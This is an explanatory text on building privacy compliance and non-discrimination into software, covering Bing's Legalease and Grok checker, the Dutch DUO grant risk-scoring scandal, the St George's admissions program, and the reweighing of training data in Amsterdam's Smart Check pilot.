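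In *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, Sen, Guha and colleagues describe a system that automated much of this work. Privacy staff write the policy in a language called Legalease, and an inventory called Grok tracks what data each program uses.

Their main example is a promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising. An IP address identifies a device's connection to the internet and gives a rough idea of its location, which can affect how much an advertiser bids. In Legalease, the promise looks like this:

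```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The first two lines forbid advertising programs from using IP addresses. The exception allows truncated addresses, with the last of their four numbers removed. For example, an auction program may not read the full address 203.0.113.77, but it may read 203.0.113, which still lets it estimate the user's location.

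The full policy also lets staff use complete addresses to detect abuse, as long as they do not combine the addresses with account information. Legalease expresses this as another exception with its own exception inside. Each exception changes only the clause immediately around it, so a policy writer can add one without rereading the whole policy. This makes Legalease easier to use than the logic for HIPAA and GLBA, but Legalease can express far fewer conditions about time.

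#### Tracing the data

To apply the rule, the checker must identify which programs use IP addresses, even if a developer has copied the addresses into a column with another name. Grok builds a graph of files, programs and users, with a link wherever data pass from one to another. Suppose a program reads a column called "ClientIP", selects the rows that look fraudulent, encrypts the addresses and saves them as "EncryptedIP". Grok traces the addresses in four stages.

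1. Logs show who ran the program and which files it read and wrote. Grok infers the program's purpose from that person's team.
2. Patterns in the column names suggest what the data are. "ClientIP" gets the label for an IP address.
3. Analysis of the code shows that the program computed "EncryptedIP" from "ClientIP" with an encryption function, so the new column gets the label for an encrypted IP address.
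4. Grok copies the labels along the links to every later file and program that uses the data.

The checker then compares each program's labels with the policy. In most programming languages, this method would soon attach sensitive labels to almost everything, because data can influence a program in many indirect ways. The languages used for Bing's data analysis were much more restricted, with no global state (shared memory that any part of a program can change) and no loops that depended on the data.

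To help Grok guess the kind of data from column and variable names, one person spent a week studying about 150,000 of them. A pattern meant to match "email" also matched "emailResponseRate", a number, and "emailProvider", a company name. The final settings included about 2,500 names for the patterns to ignore. Grok gave guesses based on names low confidence scores, and the checker used confidence scores to rank possible violations so that auditors could start with the most likely ones.

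#### Scale and accuracy

Five people set up the system. On an average day it processed 77,000 jobs and 1.1 million unique lines of code, about a fifth of which had changed since the day before. The jobs used 32 million files. Building the graph took 20 minutes, and checking four weeks of data use against the whole policy took another 10 minutes. Privacy staff could therefore test a proposed policy change in minutes, whereas manual reviews and audits took months.

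The system's weak point was its labels. Sen and colleagues chose points in the graph whose labels would spread furthest and asked 12 development teams to verify an average of 18 each. Combined with the automatic analysis, this small amount of work gave reliable labels for the types of data in 60% of the graph, but left the other 40% without them. Sen and colleagues also could not measure how many violations the system missed, because nobody had a complete set of correct labels to compare with.

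Some errors came from the method itself. Grok assumed that every input to a developer's custom function affected every output, which could produce false alarms. The system also offered little protection against a developer who deliberately used misleading names. It could not detect a program that inferred something sensitive from harmless data unless someone had labelled the result.

Privacy staff seem to have found Legalease easy enough to learn. Twelve Microsoft employees, most of them privacy champions with little coding experience, read a one-page introduction for an average of 2.4 minutes and then encoded nine policy clauses in about 14 minutes. Their answers averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale of correctness. This was a small group of volunteers, and the survey gave them the data types to choose from. The survey tested whether they could encode a policy they were given, which is easier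 than deciding what a vague policy requires.

### The case against hardcoding

Hardcoding means writing a legal or moral rule into program code. The legal scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argued in 2014 that privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded. They thought fostering the right attitude among developers would be more productive than automating compliance.

Much of the difficulty comes from European data protection law itself. Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, describe its typical answer as "yes, but", meaning that an organisation may process personal data only if it meets conditions that depend on the case. Two companies can therefore comply in different ways, even with a duty as basic as collecting only the data they need. For the letting company, three months of payslips may be reasonable for an applicant with a steady salary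 but too few for one who works only in summer. With a fixed rule of three months, the company would sometimes collect more than it needs and sometimes less.

National courts also interpret data protection law differently, so a company must either build to the strictest standard or maintain several versions of its product. The law changes too. If the 30-day limit on payslips appears in six parts of the letting company's program and an engineer updates only five, the sixth will still enforce the old limit.

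Hildebrandt raises a deeper objection in *Legal Protection by Design*. Someone has to interpret a legal norm to apply it, so someone else can dispute the interpretation. Code that enforces itself merges making a rule, applying it and judging disputes about it into one step. She also argues that people can disobey law as we understand it, and that a rule nobody can disobey is discipline or administration. She therefore calls "legal by design", the attempt to automate compliance, an oxymoron.

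Suppose a tenant loses her job and asks the letting company to send her old payslips to her own insurer, which needs them to pay her claim. A clerk would see that the company's rule about insurers was not meant for this case, but a program that simply blocks payslips to insurers would refuse, and she might have no one to appeal to.

Hildebrandt's objection is weaker against Bing's checker, which listed possible violations for people to verify. It is strongest against programs that block actions or make decisions that people cannot override. Even then, blocking can be right when a mistake would be irreversible, such as publishing every tenant's bank details.

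Hildebrandt still wants designers to bring law into software. Her alternative, legal protection by design, means building systems so that people can test them and contest their output. This might require open-source code and checks for bias in training data. She counts the GDPR's duty of data protection by design as an example. For the letting company, legal protection by design could mean stating in every refusal which rule was applied and which member of staff can override the decision.

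### What softcoding answers

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues accept that encoding data protection law is imperfect, but they do not want to give up on encoding it. They propose softcoding, which keeps rules, conditions and thresholds separate from the rest of the program so that users can inspect and change them. They expect this to help systems adapt to new law and to allow for disobedience and for control by users and judges.

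Softcoding makes a program easier to update when the law changes. If the limit for deleting payslips is a single setting, an engineer can change it from 30 days to 14 without searching the program. Softcoding also suits clear duties that organisations neglect. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority announced a fine against a property company that, according to Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, had not ensured that it erased personal data such as salary statements and contracts. An auditor could have checked a readable deletion period, though the software would still have had to delete the data.

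Softcoding helps less with contestability. A readable rule doesn't help a rejected applicant if she never sees it or if nobody has the authority to change it. Letting people change rules is also risky, since a manager could change a setting from 30 days to 3,000. The company has to decide who may change each setting, keep a record of the changes and prevent some changes altogether, which is a kind of hardcoding but probably justified.

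Readable rules can help people find out what a policy allows. Dabral, Tosch and Martens (2022), in *Exploring Consequences of Privacy Policies with Narrative Generation via Answer Set Programming*, encoded parts of HIPAA so that a program could generate sequences of events that fit the law. For instance, a patient could ask when a hospital may sell her health information. In one answer, she authorises the hospital to sell it to an advertiser, and the hospital then does so. The program also found a permitted way for an employer to obtain an employee's health information, but it no longer worked if the employee left the job before the employer asked. Dabral and colleagues built only the technical core of such a tool, so whether it would help ordinary patients is an open question.

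Open terms such as "necessary" remain the hardest problem. Moving "three months of payslips" into a settings file makes the number easier to change, but someone still has to decide how many months are necessary for a particular applicant. Datta and colleagues handle this better by marking a condition as unknown and passing it to a person, although this takes staff time and the person's decision may come after the disclosure.

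Legalease is softcoded in an important sense, because the policy is separate from the programs it governs. People at Bing could read the rule on IP addresses and see what it prohibited. But whether the checker caught a violation depended on Grok's labels, which came from thousands of name patterns and an analysis of the code. The letting company would have the same problem if a clerk saved a payslip as "scan_0412.pdf". The program would not recognise the file as a payslip, so it would send it to an insurer despite a clear rule against doing so.

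## Writing non-discrimination rules into a program

The simplest non-discrimination rule an engineer can give a program is "do not use ethnicity". To apply it, she deletes the ethnicity field from the data the program reads, along with any field that states almost the same thing, such as place of birth. The program then cannot award or deduct points for ethnic origin itself, and anyone can confirm this by reading the list of inputs. The rule prevents the most obvious kind of direct discrimination, but not discrimination through proxies.

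### How a proxy works

Suppose a grant office pays extra money to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim the money while living with them, so the office wants to visit the most doubtful addresses. Its rule flags every student whose registered address is close to their parents' home.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Students on the higher grant | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged for living near their parents | 160 | 100 |
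| Share flagged | 20% | 50% |

The minority makes up 20% of the students but 38% of those flagged (100 of 260). The program never reads anyone's ethnicity and treats minority and majority students at the same distance identically, so a test that changes only the ethnicity on a made-up file would find nothing wrong.

A criterion can be a proxy for ethnicity simply because one group meets it more often than the other, even if it doesn't reveal any one person's ethnicity. Most of the students this rule flags belong to the majority, so the flag alone would be a poor way to guess a student's ethnicity. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pension case in which the Court of Justice of the EU found indirect discrimination in a rule about part-time work, because women held more than 80% of part-time jobs in Spain.

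Nearly every fact about where people live, study or work correlates somewhat with ethnicity, so an engineer who deleted every correlated field would have little data left. Instead, she has to find out how large the disparity is and whether the criterion is worth keeping. But an office that has followed the first rule and holds no data on ethnicity cannot fill in the table above.

### The Dutch student grant

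DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a rule of this kind from 2012 to 2023. Students living away from their parents received about €200 a month more than those at home, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). DUO gave every student on the higher grant a risk score to decide whom to check. The score was higher for students in vocational education, those registered near their parents and younger students.

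The non-profit Algorithm Audit reconstructed the system for DUO in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias". DUO and municipal investigators had developed the criteria by 2010 from experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how it had chosen them. The formula was:

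risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table of ages and distances. R3 adds as many as 30 points for some older students who have been at the same address for years. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

For example, a 21-year-old registered three kilometres from her parents has an R2 of 65. If R3 is zero, she scores 78 at the lowest vocational levels and 52 at university, so she is classed as high risk only at the vocational levels.

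DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way. The Dutch data protection authority counted about 21,500 students checked between 2013 and 2022, DataGuidance reported. DutchNews.nl reported almost 27,000 home visits from 2012 to 2023, and almost 10,000 accusations.

#### What the staff added

An employee went through each region's list, usually from the highest risk score down, and chose whom to investigate. Employees had written instructions to look for students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, or in a crowded home. Distance from the parents therefore counted twice, in the formula and in the selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit.

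The instructions also exempted some students, including couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had a reason to exempt student houses, because it had checked 366 students living in them in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse. But this exemption may have shifted checks towards minority students if they were less likely to live in such houses.

Employees could also see each student's name. Algorithm Audit warned that this could lead to unconscious bias and suggested hiding the names. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but they did not investigate how the disparity in manual selection arose, so its cause remains unclear.

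#### Measuring the disparity without each student's origin

The first public evidence came in 2023 from journalists who spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that 97% of the 376 cases involved students with ethnic minority roots, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from other accused students. The consultancy PwC then used figures on migration background by postcode, a method Algorithm Audit had rejected because students may not resemble their neighbours. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) explains that hard figures were missing until Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied them.

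DUO did not record students' origin, but Statistics Netherlands had records of where the students and their parents were born. It linked these to DUO's data on education, age, distance, risk category, selection and outcome. It then gave the auditors only group totals, such as how many of the high-risk students selected for a check had a parent born outside Europe. It rounded each total to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors requested totals for 1,401 groups and never saw any individual student's origin.

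An auditor can find the disparity in the invented grant office from the four group totals in the table (800, 200, 160 and 100), without seeing anyone's name. But she can compare only the groups she asked for. Statistics Netherlands also keeps no separate count of migrants' grandchildren, so nobody could test whether the system disadvantaged them.

*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (Algorithm Audit, 2024) reports that in 2014 the share of students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe or with a parent who was) rose at every stage.

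| Stage in 2014 | Students | Non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the higher grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, these students were 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating and 6.2 times as likely to be selected. DUO selected about 3.2% of them and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. They were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

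The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Algorithm Audit attributes the result largely to excessive checking, since an agency finds more misuse in a group it checks more often. But more checking does not explain why about 60% of the checks on these students found misuse, compared with about 16% of the checks on everyone else. Misuse may have been more common among the minority students DUO selected, or the visits may have been biased too, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The education minister suspected that the distortion extended to the visits, according to *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter published by parliament.

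The 2019 figures show why auditors need to test the whole process. By then, most students on the higher grant were in vocational education. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, partly because DUO often had no address for their parents and put these students in an "unknown" category. Yet staff were 3.6 times as likely to select them. An auditor who compared only the formula's high-risk ratings would have missed this disparity.

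Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the bias without using data on origin. Their tool sorted the 2014 students into clusters that differed in how often DUO rated them high risk. In the cluster with the highest rate, 50%, the students were mostly in vocational education and lived near their parents. The researchers used the official totals to estimate that 41% of this cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% of the cluster with the lowest rate. DUO's formula was so simple that anyone could see which students would score highest, so such a tool is probably more useful for systems that nobody can read. The tool alone also cannot show that the students it finds belong to a protected group.

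#### What the authorities concluded

In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination. DataGuidance reported that in November the data protection authority found DUO had breached the GDPR by basing its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. DUO had also never evaluated the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) argued that the system discriminated by race and socio-economic status.

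The government has since set aside €80 million for a compensation scheme, half of it for running costs. The scheme may take until 2030. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that even people who had not lived independently can receive money, because the government considers the evidence against them unlawful. DUO still makes home visits, but its page *Student finance and the student travel product* states that it now picks them at random and uses no individual profiles.

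### The admissions program at St George's

DUO's criteria seem to have disadvantaged a minority by accident. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program that deliberately took account of applicants' race and sex. The British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988) describes how this happened.

A member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote the program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and to make the choices more consistent. He studied how the selectors graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The selectors had favoured white men, so the program did too.

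The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or race.

There was no ethnicity field to delete here. A rule against using ethnicity also has to cover inferring it. The letting company, for example, would have to keep surnames out of its scoring rules. Testing made-up applications that differed only in the surname would have revealed the discrimination in the St George's program, but DUO's formula would have passed.

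The high correlation with the selectors also shows the danger of judging a program by how well it reproduces past decisions, because a closer match means that it repeats more of the selectors' discrimination. The editorial says the program introduced no new bias, which is probably fair, but the program applied the old bias to every applicant.

Anyone at the school who read the program could have seen what it did. Many of the staff did not know what it contained, and those who knew did not report it. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls that most colleagues ostracised him and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. The school accepted the Commission's findings and changed its admissions procedure, according to Hansard's *St. George's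 Medical School* (1988).

The school nevertheless admitted more minority students than most other London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. A discriminatory rule can therefore go unnoticed when the overall result looks respectable, particularly if nobody knows how many minority candidates applied. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form so that schools could find out.

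### Testing and repairing a criterion

A criterion that disadvantages an ethnic group can still be lawful if it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, so an engineer has to examine each such criterion. She measures the disparity, asks for the justification, looks for a less harmful alternative, then rewrites the rule and tests it again.

She first examines each criterion separately because their effects can differ. At DUO in 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Distance also worked against students with a non-European background. Age worked in their favour, because they tended to be older and the formula gave younger students higher scores, but not by enough to cancel out the effects of education level and distance. The chosen measure of fairness determines which groups and outcomes to compare.

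#### Asking for the justification

To justify a criterion, DUO would have had to show with a random sample that the criterion helped to predict misuse. Its ordinary checks could not show this, because its own profile had influenced whom it checked. DUO had two random samples, of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit found too little support in them for using age. Education was significantly related to misuse in the first sample but not in the second. Some distance categories, including living very near the parents, were consistently related to misuse in both.

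These samples were small. Fewer than 4% of the students in them had misused the grant, about 14 people in the first sample and 11 in the second. The results therefore show that DUO lacked good evidence for using education and age, but do not prove that these are irrelevant. That is still a serious failing, since an organisation should be able to defend the criteria it relies on. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the minister accepted that education type was not a justified criterion, although Dutch equal treatment law does not protect education type itself.

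DUO cannot justify any one criterion by pointing out that more than a third of its checks found misuse, because that success rate results from the formula and the manual selection together. The size of the effect matters too. If misuse is 10% more common in one group, a formula that raises that group's score by far more than 10% is disproportionate.

#### Finding an alternative

Suppose 40 of the invented grant office's 1,000 students misuse the grant. The office could compare its distance rule with an alternative that flags students whose post goes to their parents' address, which is more direct evidence of where the students live.

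| | Lives near parents | Post goes to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority students flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Minority students flagged | 100 of 200 (50%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Cases of misuse found | 20 | 12 |
| Visits that find no misuse | 240 | 50 |

The new rule finds eight fewer cases but needs 62 visits instead of 260. If the office uses the other 198 visits for random checks on the remaining students, it can expect to find about six more cases, for a total of 18. Minority students would then receive just over 20% of the visits, close to their share of all students. The distance rule finds only two more cases with the same 260 visits, so the office would struggle to argue that the rule is necessary.

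The alternative will not always be so good. If the new rule found only two cases, the office would have a stronger argument for using distance. The calculation would show the tradeoff, but someone would still have to decide how much extra detection could justify the disparity.

#### Rewriting and retesting

Removing a criterion can have unexpected effects. If DUO had dropped the education factor, both 21-year-olds in the earlier example would have scored 65. The vocational student would have stayed high risk, and the university student would have become high risk too. The formula would have treated them equally, but DUO would have had to raise the cut-off to avoid flagging more people.

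The engineer therefore has to run the whole population through the new version and count again. She should also count the people the staff select. Correcting the formula at DUO would have achieved little while the instructions still sent employees to students living near their parents.

### Why nobody challenged DUO's rules

Written rules make most of this work easier, because anyone who has them can recalculate the scores without a given criterion. DUO's criteria had appeared in letters to parliament and in court judgments since 2012, and the Tweede Kamer (2017) published a question about them from a member of parliament, with the minister's answer. Even so, Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO about possible bias before the scandal.

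One reason is that the rules look harmless. It makes sense to suspect a student who claims to have moved out but is registered around the corner from her parents. The minister later pointed out that students with Turkish or Moroccan parents live closer to home on average. A reader needs to know this to see the problem, and can't learn it from the program alone.

DUO also looked for the wrong kind of discrimination. After the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, DUO checked the profile for direct discrimination and correctly found none, but apparently nobody considered indirect discrimination. DUO's regular reviews covered effectiveness, privacy and misuse of the grant. It had no internal standard for how large a disparity would count as indirect discrimination or what could justify one, so even a worrying figure might not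 have led to action.

An individual student could not see the pattern from her own case either. It became visible when journalists asked lawyers about hundreds of cases. But Statistics Netherlands already recorded where students and their parents were born, so DUO could probably have requested similar group totals years earlier.

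## Choosing and correcting training data to prevent discrimination

An engineer who objects to one of DUO's criteria can delete it and recalculate the scores. The letting company's learned model has no written criteria, so an engineer has to change the 9,000 old applications it learns from. The right change depends on what is wrong with the data.

### Three faults in training data

A group may be missing or nearly missing from the training data. Suppose only 90 of the 9,000 applications came from seasonal workers, most of whom belong to one ethnic minority. For other applicants, three months without income often means late rent. Seasonal workers have such a gap every winter, save for it and pay on time. A model that predicts late rent will mostly learn the majority's pattern, because the data contain 99 other applicants for every seasonal worker. If its predictions are correct for 90% of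 the others and 50% of the seasonal workers, its overall accuracy is still 89.6%. The engineer will miss the problem unless she tests seasonal workers separately.

Biased labels are a different fault. A label is the outcome attached to a training example, such as the staff's decision on an application. If the staff rejected reliable applicants with foreign surnames, the data may include plenty of minority applicants but have the wrong labels for them. Collecting more applications from the same office would only add more wrong labels.

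The data may also be an accurate record of an unequal world. Suppose the labels correctly show who paid rent late, and one minority pays late more often because local employers give its members irregular shifts. Changing these labels would make the data false, and collecting more data would show the same difference. The company could let tenants pay on the day their wages arrive, which might reduce late payments. It could also accept a little more risk so that this group has a fair chance of a flat. The company has to decide whether to do either, because correcting the data cannot settle how it should treat tenants.

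All three faults can produce the same disparity in a model's output, so the engineer has to look for each one. Comparing the data with the full list of applicants will show whether a group is missing. To check for biased labels, she can ask someone to reassess a random sample of applications with the names hidden. If the new assessor mostly agrees with the old decisions, the disparity is more likely to reflect real differences between applicants, although the assessor may share the old staff's assumptions.

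Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, review research that traces many failures blamed on algorithms to skewed labels and gaps in data coverage. They complain that AI regulations set goals for training data but provide few methods for selecting and weighting it.

### Collecting, relabelling and resampling

When a group is missing from the training data, the natural remedy is to collect more data about it. The letting company could ask a housing charity to help it find seasonal workers who are willing to share their rent records. To learn how rejected applicants would have paid, it could award a few flats by lottery among everyone who can afford them and record their payments for a year. Some of these tenants would pay late. Collecting more data would also mean gathering more personal information about a small minority, which conflicts with the duty to collect only what is necessary.

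Relabelling is the natural remedy for biased labels. People can judge old cases again, but that is slow. In 2012 the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described an automatic method, which they called massaging, along with several other ways to prepare data.

Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 10 of 50 from group B. To correct this data by massaging, a program first learns to rank the applicants by how likely the employer was to hire them. It then changes the labels of the ten highest-ranked rejected applicants in B to "hired" and those of the ten lowest-ranked hired applicants in A to "rejected". Each group now has 20 hires, a rate of 40%. The method assumes that the wrong decisions were the borderline ones. But the program learns the ranking from the employer's original decisions, so an applicant ranked far down the list because of prejudice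 will stay rejected.

Resampling keeps the labels but changes how many copies of each example are in the training data. To reach the same 40%, the engineer could drop ten of A's hired applicants and ten of B's rejected ones, then duplicate ten of A's rejected applicants and all ten of B's hired ones. But duplicates do not add information. If she includes each seasonal worker's application ten times, the model trains on 900 applications from only 90 people and may learn accidental details about them.

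### Reweighing

Reweighing, another of Kamiran and Calders's methods, gives training examples different weights so that group membership and outcome become statistically independent. It keeps every example and every label. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

weight = number expected if group and outcome were independent / actual number

The invented employer hired 40 of its 100 applicants. If hiring had been independent of group, it would have hired 40% of the 50 applicants in group A, or 20. It hired 30, so each person hired from group A gets a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67.

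| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, rejected | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, hired | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| B, rejected | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 20 out of 50, or 40%. During training, the weight multiplies the penalty for getting an example wrong, so a mistake about someone hired from B counts three times as much as a mistake about someone hired from A.

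The weights depend only on the four totals, so they can't show which individual decisions were wrong. Reweighing would give identical weights to two employers with these totals, even if they had made their decisions very differently. Suppose one rejected ten well-qualified people from group B out of prejudice and hired ten unqualified people from group A. The other hired every qualified applicant and nobody else, in a town where the better schools had mostly admitted children from group A.

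The ten people whom the prejudiced employer wrongly rejected keep the label "rejected". Each gets a weight of 0.75, the same as the 30 people from B whom it had good reason to reject. The model still learns to reject applicants like them, though each example counts for less. The other employer's labels were accurate, so reweighing trains the model on a hiring pattern that never existed. That may be a defensible policy for widening access, but the employer should not describe it as correcting an error.

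Equal rates in the weighted data don't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions. The model learns from everything in the applications, including proxies for group membership, and may combine this information in ways that the four totals don't control. So the engineer has to test the trained model, preferably on new applicants.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to screen welfare applications. A caseworker normally looked for mistakes in each application and sent doubtful ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators, find a higher share of applications with real problems and avoid bias.

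The main evidence comes from an investigation by three news organisations. The city gave them its code and several versions of the model. Because data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests. One limitation is that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the new figures led to much the same conclusions.

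#### The training data

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual inputs.

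The data had at least two faults. The city admitted that its staff had to use their own judgement to decide whether a case was "investigation-worthy", so the labels could contain their biases. The data also covered only people the city had already investigated. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data is likely to greatly overestimate the rate of problems among ordinary applicants.

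#### The first bias test

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

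Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure alone, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, while the other measures indicated bias in the opposite direction. The city chose the second measure, the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

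The same figures show a drawback of this choice. Dividing the second row by the third shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had achieved perfect equality by its own measure, wrongly flagging 14% of each group, a Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 26% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant in the same position a 35% chance.

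The difference between 53% and 40% is also not enough to identify the fault in the data. Non-Dutch applicants may really have made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in a foreign language, or staff may have judged them more harshly.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch people than non-Dutch people. The first model therefore did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias, at least by this measure.

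#### The reweighing

The city's team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases involving non-Western applicants and more to those involving Western applicants. For cases that were not investigation-worthy, they did the opposite. Like the people hired from group A in the invented example, non-Western applicants labeled "investigation-worthy" got less weight because there were more of them than expected.

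On the earlier applications, the reweighed model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened this gap. It also widened the gap between nationalities in the share of flags that were wrong. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently, and the journalists found the disparity later.

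Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighing by nationality would not ensure fairness for narrower groups, such as migrant women. Nationality is also an imperfect measure of ethnicity, because it groups a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco with all other Dutch citizens.

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, was the strongest opponent. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for the city to end the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Better training data could not have resolved that objection, because the council opposed screening people this way at all.

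#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighed model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. According to that entry, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

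The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one.

The model flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. That cut-off was probably too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data, which would explain the excess of investigations. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from the earlier ones, so that a correction fitted to the old data pushed the new results too far the other way.

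Chance may also have played a part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But even if the model treated both sexes alike, about 15% of such pilots would produce a gap at least that large in either direction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that simple bias measures often give false alarms for small groups and recommends statistical tests suited to each group's size. The same caution applies to apparent improvements, including the one from reweighing.

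#### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

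Stopping seems to have been right. Even if the reversed bias was partly due to chance, the model had failed to reduce investigations, which was its main purpose. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists advantages the city had expected before the pilot, including equal treatment and better detection.

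### Balanced data can still produce a biased model

Researchers had already found that balancing the training data was not enough to prevent bias. In 2019 Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise objects and activities in photographs, using photographs chosen so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. A separate program then predicted the sex of the person in each photograph from the labels alone, and it was more accurate with the models' labels than with the correct ones. The models had strengthened the link between labels and gender, about as much as they would have without balancing.

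Wang and colleagues suggested that features without labels could cause this. Suppose the photographs show equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will then wrongly report cooking more often for women than for men. An engineer who checked only the labels for gender and cooking would not find the problem.

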